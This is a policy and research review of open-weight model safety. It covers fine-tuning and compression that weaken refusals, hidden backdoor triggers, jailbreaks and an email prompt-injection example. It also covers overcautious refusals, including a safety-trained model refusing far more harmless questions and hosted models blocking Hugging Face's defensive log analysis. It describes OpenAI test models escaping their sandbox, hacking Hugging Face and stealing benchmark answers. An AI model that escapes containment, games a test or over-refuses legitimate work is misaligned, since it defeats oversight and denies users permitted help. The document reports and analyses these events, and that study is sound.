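The paper's summary chart shows reasoning models doing worse on all six measures, but it combines results from models trained in different ways. The safety score comes from distilled models, the stereotyping score from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four from models trained on worked solutions, so no single model necessarily did worse on all six. The privacy result depends heavily on the training method. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal data, ordinary models still leaked it 22.4% of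 the time, compared with 82.7% for models trained on worked solutions and 5.1% for distilled models.

The figures for worked solutions also seem to partly reflect a breakdown in the models, which refused most of the moral questions and answered almost no questions about current events correctly. An adopter would notice these failures within an hour but could miss a doubled rate of stereotyped answers for months.

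### The price of safety in reasoning

Safety training can damage reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples, testing two datasets. One paired each harmful question with a brief, fixed line of thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, included long reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
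|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on brief refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training, perhaps because it had also learned to stop thinking early. Training on SafeChain reduced reasoning ability less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. When another model, LIMO, was trained on SafeChain, its score on a graduate-level science test fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose by one point.

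Later work has reduced this loss in reasoning ability. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reported that reasoning stays close to its original level when safety training updates only a small set of added weights. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training hurt reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the fixes available at the time still left a slight loss.

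Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackle the conflict inside each training step. They calculate one adjustment to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning, then correct the safety adjustment:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [ min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] × gᵣ

- gₛ is the safety adjustment and gᵣ the reasoning adjustment, each a list with one number per weight.
- gₛ·gᵣ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is negative when the adjustments conflict.
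- ‖gᵣ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in gᵣ.

If a model has only two weights, and gₛ is (1, −1) and gᵣ is (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the corrected safety adjustment is (1, 0). Training still changes the first weight to improve safety, but drops the change to the second that would have worked against reasoning. If the adjustments don't conflict, the formula leaves gₛ unchanged. The protection for reasoning is only approximate, because the formula assumes small steps.

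On a model with 7 billion parameters, the full method raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The team also used 1,024 chips to train DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1's rate of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Much of the training's downside showed up as over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless but alarming-looking questions before the training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The published ability scores seem to come from the version trained without those examples, so they don't show what abilities the less restrictive version lost.

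### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Few adopters have 1,024 chips, but many can afford to fine-tune. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. After one pass through the data, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst grade.

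| Training data | Llama 2, before → after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | Not applicable |

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful may make it less cautious. Safety generally declined more when each training step made larger changes to the weights. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected subjects.

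GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety than Llama 2 did, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the problem. OpenAI already screened customers' training data for harmful examples, but such screening doesn't help when every example is harmless. The host can still test the adapted model, add safety examples to the customer's data, or withdraw the model. As an example of withdrawal, Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update after outsiders found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm.

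### Fourteen models from the public shelves

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, studied models that other people had already fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, whereas Qi's team chose the training data themselves. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, narrowed the list with keywords and a language model that rated the documentation, and made the final choice by hand. The main study covered 14 models in two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and used up to 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks. Smaller samples covered two larger families.

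The table shows how far the average derivative differed from its official instruction-following model, in points out of 100. A plus sign means the derivative did better.

| Family and number of derivatives | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
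| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The loss of 4.9 points in the smallest Llama family overstates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight models counted as derivatives is the base model from which Meta made the instruction-following version, so it had no safety training to lose. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points, and about two-thirds of that comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO. The median loss is 2 points.

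Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the Qwen average. Sushi-Coder's score on harmful requests fell by 13.5 points, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC's rose by 18.5. Qwen3-1.7B-FC apparently improved by refusing more requests of all kinds, since its score for answering harmless ones fell by almost 30 points.

These averages are weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most, but also deliberately included unsafe ones, such as a model trained on harmful data. Nobody knows which bias is stronger. The grading was also noisy. Three language models judged each reply, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of replies. Removing a Llama model's refusals lowered its score by only 1.9 points, which suggests that the score is insensitive or that the original model, which scored only 55.8, refused too little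 to begin with.

The spread of results in the study is more useful than the averages. Neither a derivative's stated purpose nor the safety notes on its model card predicted its results. Larger models did not consistently do better either, although four derivatives per family are too few to settle that.

### Compression

Adopters often quantise a model, storing each weight less precisely (for example, in 4 bits instead of 16) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), quantising models to 4 bits made them give deceptive answers more often and comply with more unsafe requests. The models still scored well on clear, explicit instructions, so a quick quality check could easily have missed the change.

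*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reviews earlier experiments showing that compression can remove a model's refusals while its score on a standard measure of text prediction stays good. In one experiment, compression restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that a model had been trained to forget. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved trustworthiness, so the damage isn't inevitable. An adopter can't predict the effect from the number of bits and has to test the compressed copy.

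### A procedure for adopters

The housing association should begin by checking the model card for the exact version it plans to use, the tests behind each claim, and any mention of privacy or bias. It may find very little. Kini and colleagues found no tests of bias or privacy in the technical reports of five open reasoning models or model families. The reports for three proprietary families covered bias but not privacy. A card's claims can also be accurate for a different model, such as the uncompressed original. The association should be wary of claims without numbers and of numbers it can't roughly reproduce.

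It should then test the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompts and settings and the compressed form it will run. Without the first test, it can't tell whether its fine-tuning caused a fault or the model already had it. The prompts should come from its own work, such as a tenant asking how to kill rats, a caller trying to get a neighbour's new address, or someone insisting on a rule that doesn't exist.

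Such a test often fails because it is too small. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing all 30 prompts in a 30-prompt test. Ruling out a 1% rate with similar confidence takes about 300 prompts. A test is too small if a second batch of prompts produces a noticeably different score. Staff can detect unreliable grading by rereading a sample and checking whether they agree with the automated judge.

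Hidden triggers are harder to find. Qi's team trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose answers got the worst safety rating on only 4.2% of harmful requests, but on 63.3% when three nonsense words were added to the end of the request. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, so it is safer to start from the developer's official weights than from a stranger's fine-tune.

If fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, the association can repeat it with safety examples mixed in. In Qi's experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, 500 such examples cut the rate of worst-grade answers from 31.8% to 19.7%. Using 1,000 gave no further improvement, and the rate never returned to the original 5.5%. Han and Takahashi's method needs no retraining. They compare the official model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and turn the difference into a small set of weight changes that strengthens refusal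 in its derivatives. This raised the average safety score by 8.5 points in the smallest Llama family. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen family, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered performance on harmless requests by 7.6, so the repaired model needs the full test again.

A separate filter model adds protection that the association's fine-tuning can't erode. The association might give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that no reply may contain another tenant's details. A filter fails when the policy omits a case, when it misreads a message, or when judging the message requires facts it doesn't have. For example, it can't detect that a telephone number belongs to the wrong tenant without access to the records. Complaints can reveal messages that the filter wrongly passed. Wrongly blocked messages are harder to notice, because a tenant who reports violence at home and gets no answer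 may not write again. Staff therefore need to read samples of both blocked and passed messages.

Restricting an agent's actions matters more than restricting what it says. Suppose someone tries to hijack the agent with an email telling it to forward the rent ledger. If the software lets the agent open only the sender's own file, the theft fails even if the model obeys. The software could also let the agent book small repairs alone but require a person's approval for payments or deletions.

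Permissions usually fail when they are combined. Access to all records and the ability to send email may each look harmless, but together they are enough for a leak. Approval fails when staff click yes out of habit. Both problems can show up in the agent's activity log, the first as opened files that the agent didn't need for the email, and the second as hundreds of approvals that each took two seconds.

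The association should repeat its tests after any change to the weights, the compression, the system prompt, the filter or the agent's tools. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models that passed safety tests and then became unsafe after a single update on 32 harmless examples. Researchers designed the models to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident, but it does show that a passing result can stop being valid after one update.

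Retesting fails if the association reuses prompts that are in its training data. Scores then stay high while complaints rise, and drop only when the prompts are new. Retesting also fails if nobody knows that anything has changed. A cloud company hosting an open-weight model could replace it with a compressed copy without telling its customers. Running a short set of fixed prompts every day would probably expose the switch, because many answers would change on the same day.

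## Do open weights undermine safeguards? The arguments

Some researchers argue that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would leave small teaching models open to everyone, add identity checks as models become more capable, and let only vetted organisations use the strongest ones, without downloading them. The case for restriction has five premises:

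1. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards in them.
2. Safeguards on hosted models work well enough to make a difference.
3. Open-weight models are capable enough to add serious harm.
4. That harm outweighs the benefits of publishing.
5. Restricting publication would reduce the harm even though developers in other countries publish capable models.

The argument depends on all five premises. For example, if people could get past a hosted model's safeguards as easily as they can remove refusals from a downloaded copy, keeping the weights private wouldn't protect anyone.

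### Removing safeguards from published weights

Hardly anyone disputes that people can remove trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Most people don't need to do this themselves, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered copies, according to a count by Özcan and colleagues.

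Check Point Research (2026) found that people on cybercrime forums, at every skill level, were exploring open models they could run themselves because they wanted to avoid moderation and account bans and keep their work private. Some had installed versions without refusals, including one built on a Mistral model from 2023, apparently because they cared more about compliance than capability.

Some models need little alteration. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers got past its refusals with little effort. The safety non-profit SaferAI had a similar experience with GLM-5.2, which refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight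 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. ("Dual-use" describes work that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.)

Data filtering is the main exception to this premise, since the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining far better than models with safeguards added later. But that evidence covers only small models and factual knowledge of biology, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at writing exploits after Moonshot cut data from its training. The premise is therefore true of refusals and, so far, of hacking ability, but too broad for biology.

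Toh and Jain add that safety tests of a released model are weak evidence about the safety of its modified versions, which nobody has to test before use. Adversarial fine-tuning before release partly addresses this objection.

### How well hosted safeguards hold

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several had already done a great deal of damage when Anthropic intervened. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection.

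In another case, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole an AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account bans work poorly against this tactic because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. A refusal also failed when Claude declined to produce a weekly surveillance report for a Chinese security user but, after further prompting, wrote guidance that named ten citizens as targets for police control.

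The safeguards did better in biology, where Anthropic's filters are strictest. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that covertly gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

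In a second case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Because of filters on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher could use only two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The company does not allege that the scientists in these cases meant harm.

Anthropic's filter let two projects on venoms and toxins go ahead almost unhindered, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't identify intent in such work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

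Filters therefore seem to have achieved more than bans, which a persistent operator could soon get around. But the chikungunya platform's operator also got around the filters by sending more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. A host's filter protects the public only to the extent that the alternatives are worse. Supporters of restriction can cite this as a reason not to let strong models become freely available, while opponents can reply that one company's safeguards achieve little by themselves.

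A consultant used Claude, a proprietary model, to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Claude's safeguards did not stop the consultant from building it. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering, but the finished platform continued to work because it runs on local models, presumably open-weight ones, that no company could switch off.

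Hosting also lets a government intervene after release, when published weights could no longer be recalled. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards against hacking, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

Anthropic can report only the misuse it found, and it doesn't estimate how much it missed. It also sells hosted models, so it benefits if readers conclude that hosting is safer. Still, much of what it reports is unflattering to the company, which makes the report more credible. Only one case, which concerned illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos models, but both had been available for only part of the period. The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that a host can slow misuse, keep some users away from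 its best models and learn what they are attempting. It does not show that a host can keep out a well-funded group for long.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the capability gap depend on which abilities researchers measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identifies the first publicly available closed model to match an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The lag is the number of days since that closed model came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks general ability and hacking separately, and AISI measures only hacking.

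| Ability and source | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| General, Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| General, Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average for the best models since January | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
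| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap isn't closing steadily. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, which is how Kimi's reached 93 days. Closed developers may also have had models with these scores long before releasing them, so the gap between what the public can download and what exists could be wider.

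Epoch AI's estimate for hacking predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That model later matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which suggests a lag of about five months on simulated networks.

### What people can do with them

A six-month lag doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI ran a more direct test using security fixes for the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of a fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read the fix, find the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

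Open-weight models are also cheap enough for attackers to try repeatedly. AISI put the price of one run at its simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others, and the network had no active defenders, so these are not the prices of successful attacks on real companies.

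Some specialists think the model matters less than the software around it. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, places much of the danger in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and act alone. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including what an agent has permission to do. Securing the whole system is good advice for a company protecting itself from its own agents, but it offers less protection from attackers, who build or download their own harness. Anthropic notes that publicly available frameworks now automate each step of an attack.

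Records of actual misuse long suggested that criminals mostly preferred hosted models. Transmit Security, which sells security products, cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. It also reports that some products advertised to criminals as private malicious models were wrappers around commercial services. In its review of late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

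More recent reports describe a larger role for open-weight models. In August, Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for developing malware. According to OODA Loop's summary of the same research, the groups mainly used open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's, which they could customise, although TeamT5 could not always identify the model. A month earlier, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations.

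These reports don't show how much releasing the weights contributed to the attacks. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so an attacker who uses one has not necessarily downloaded it. The number of attacks could also have doubled partly because the groups had more staff or new orders. But the older evidence is biased in the other direction, because Anthropic can search its own records for spies and criminals, while nobody can search the private machines that run downloaded models. Documented cases therefore overstate how widely hosted models are misused compared with open ones.

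On balance, the premise is well supported for hacking, where the best open-weight models can already do work that criminals would pay for. For biological weapons, the evidence is test results and signs of interest, such as the scientists who went to great lengths to get access to Claude. No known biological attack has used an open-weight model.

### The Hugging Face incident

Events in July 2026 gave each side of the debate a new example. Over one weekend, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It had reduced their refusals and run them without the filters it uses for the public, so that it could measure their full capability.

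The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software packages only through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to break into its servers and take the answers from its database.

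According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted alarm system flagged the intrusion, and the security team then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to hosted American models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

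The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model had helped an American company deal with an attack by American models.

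Commentators drew different lessons from the episode. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Wei (2026) argued in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer. Hugging Face was more restrained in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

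The attack itself is weak evidence about open weights. The attackers were closed models whose developer had deliberately lowered their safeguards, so the incident did not test the protections that the public gets. It did show that keeping weights private offers no protection if a developer can't contain a model during its own tests.

The defence is better evidence because it shows a benefit of open weights in an emergency. Supporters of restriction can reply that vetted access would have worked as well. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. But Hugging Face needed help immediately, and a smaller or less well-known company might wait longer for approval. Foerster told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.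 Vetted access to a hosted model would also have meant sending stolen credentials to another company.

How much of this benefit a restriction would remove depends on which models it covers. AISI tested the leading open-weight models and judged GLM-5.2 the most capable at hacking, so a rule against publishing the strongest such models might have blocked the one Hugging Face used. A weaker model might have been enough, since reading a log is easier than breaking into a network, but Hugging Face does not report trying one.

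### Weighing harm against benefit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the institutions most worried about open weights, acknowledges their advantages. It needs access to weights for some of its safety research, and in an earlier paper it credited open-weight models with reducing market concentration. But it holds that publishing a model with dangerous hacking abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and it counts withholding high-risk weights among the strong defences.

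Toh and Jain accept most of these benefits, but think people can get them from models below the frontier. That is plausible for a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes or a school that teaches how language models work, but less convincing for security. Delangue argues that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders those capabilities.

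Weaker open models would also do little about concentrated power. Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to leaving the most powerful AI systems to a few companies. If everyone could download the second-best models, those companies would still control the best ones. Supporters of restriction can answer that publishing the weights spreads dangerous abilities as well as power, and that governments can regulate a few companies more easily than millions of unknown users.

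Comparing the two sides numerically requires estimates that nobody has. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth $1 billion and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is also $1 billion, so neither choice is better. Publishing is clearly worthwhile if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and reckless if it is 1 in 100. Researchers can't use tests of biology knowledge to estimate the probability of a rare disaster to within a factor of ten.

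Hacking is easier to assess because attacks are frequent, most do limited damage, and investigators can sometimes establish which tools the attackers used. A few years of records might show whether open-weight models have helped attackers more than defenders. For now, this premise has the least evidence, and the answer may differ between subjects. A model that is worth publishing despite its hacking ability may not be worth publishing if it can also guide a novice through making a pathogen.

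### Whether restriction would work

Stoica also objects on practical grounds. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones. Governments may have reached a similar view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

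The capability estimates support Stoica's argument about restrictions by the United States alone. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, an attacker could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model. An American rule would matter more if an American company were about to publish the strongest open-weight model.

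Restriction could still give defenders more time to prepare, especially if several countries adopted it. But the Firefox exploits worked because users hadn't yet received fixes that already existed, so extra months would help little unless suppliers also delivered updates faster.

Moonshot's data cuts, Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's release policy show that foreign developers are also concerned about the risk. Few companies can train models at this level, so an agreement among them is easier to imagine than one among all software developers. Wei, who defends open models, also wants countries to cooperate on managing the risks. However, these companies' restraint is voluntary, and a single strong release by another developer could undo its effect.

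### Copying from closed models

Stoica's objection would be weaker if open-weight models owed much of their progress to closed ones. They might, through distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. If Anthropic is right about the scale, closed developers could slow open-weight progress by stopping the copying.

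Filters on proprietary models might already be limiting what other models learn from their answers. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models with their filters off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation based on allegations that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, those answers would have contained little about attacks, and Kimi would have learned general programming without the more dangerous skills.

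This explanation is less reassuring given Anthropic's own finding that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely mention either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later improvement also suggests that any such gap can close quickly.

The copying has proved difficult to stop. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the role of copying, since it competes with the companies it accuses.

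### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, propose release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. They reject both a general ban and letting each developer decide for itself, as happens now. In the most sensitive fields, their conditions might limit the weights to verified users. This would preserve some research and private use, but one careless or dishonest recipient could leak a copy.

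They also want society to become harder to harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order should screen requests for dangerous sequences, and power grid operators should meet higher security standards. Such measures help whichever country a model comes from and whether or not its weights are public, so they remain useful even if Stoica is right that restriction will fail. However, they take years and cost money, and developers who publish weights do not have to pay for them.

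### Disagreements about fact and about value

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Investigators could record which model an attacker used and whether it was a downloaded copy. Hosted providers could publish how often they refuse legitimate security teams and how long those teams wait for vetted access. Researchers could give the Hugging Face log to weaker open-weight models and see which complete the analysis. The defensive case for publishing the strongest weights would be weaker if approval took an hour and a modest model could do the work. Waits of several weeks would count against restriction, because they would leave more companies unprotected.

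No amount of data would settle some other disagreements. Two people who accept the same 1 in 1,000 estimate may still disagree about whether large everyday benefits justify risking a disaster, especially when the victims might not be the people who benefit. Delangue treats having to ask permission as bad in itself, while someone who fears engineered pandemics may regard it as the purpose of the system.

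They also disagree about who should decide. Dean Ball helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open models and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. Toh and Jain would let an independent body define the tiers of access. Özcan and her coauthors want shared standards, and warn that without progress each release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". These positions reflect different views about whether developers should have to prove that publication is safe or governments should have to prove that it is dangerous.

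Companies on both sides of the debate also have commercial interests in it. Toh and Jain list Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, Hugging Face's business depends on open ones, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run either. The companies don't always act in line with these positions. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, while Meta kept those of Muse Spark private.

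## What governments ask of open-weight developers

Governments have taken different approaches to AI while the debate over open weights continues. The European Union has binding rules with an exemption for open models. In the United States, some states have passed laws, while the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. China mainly regulates AI services offered to its public. Most of these rules cover models or developers in general, so their effect on an open-weight model depends on whether its developer can still comply after others have copies.

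### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, treats uploading weights to a public library as placing a model on the market. The developer then counts as the provider, wherever it is based, and the library does not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the lower limit for a general-purpose model at roughly 10²³ floating-point operations (calculations) during training. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that many.

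The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from two documentation duties, and another article exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Proprietary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
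| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Only the last row concerns safety work that developers do before release, and it applies to neither type of ordinary model. The exemption therefore only reduces an open developer's paperwork, because these rules don't require safety training for a proprietary model of the same kind either.

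"Open-source" has a looser meaning here than in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. DeepSeek's MIT licence would qualify, but Meta's Llama licences would not, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the European Commission disqualifies licences with that kind of limit. A developer can sell optional support or hosting without losing the exemption if the free download remains available. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission accepts proportionate bans on seriously dangerous uses.

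### Where the exemption ends

A model loses the exemption when it presents "systemic risk", which the Act defines by whether its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such abilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence is not "a sufficient reason" to exempt a developer from these duties.

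Training computation is commonly estimated by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use for each token and by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the base of its R1 model, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3 was therefore at about a third of the threshold, although it was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it concludes that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That is harder to show for a model several months behind the frontier, even one more dangerous than anything available a year earlier.

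A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model lacks such abilities, but not that its safeguards contain them. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for avoiding the classification. They count only towards the duty to reduce the risk, which applies once the model is classified.

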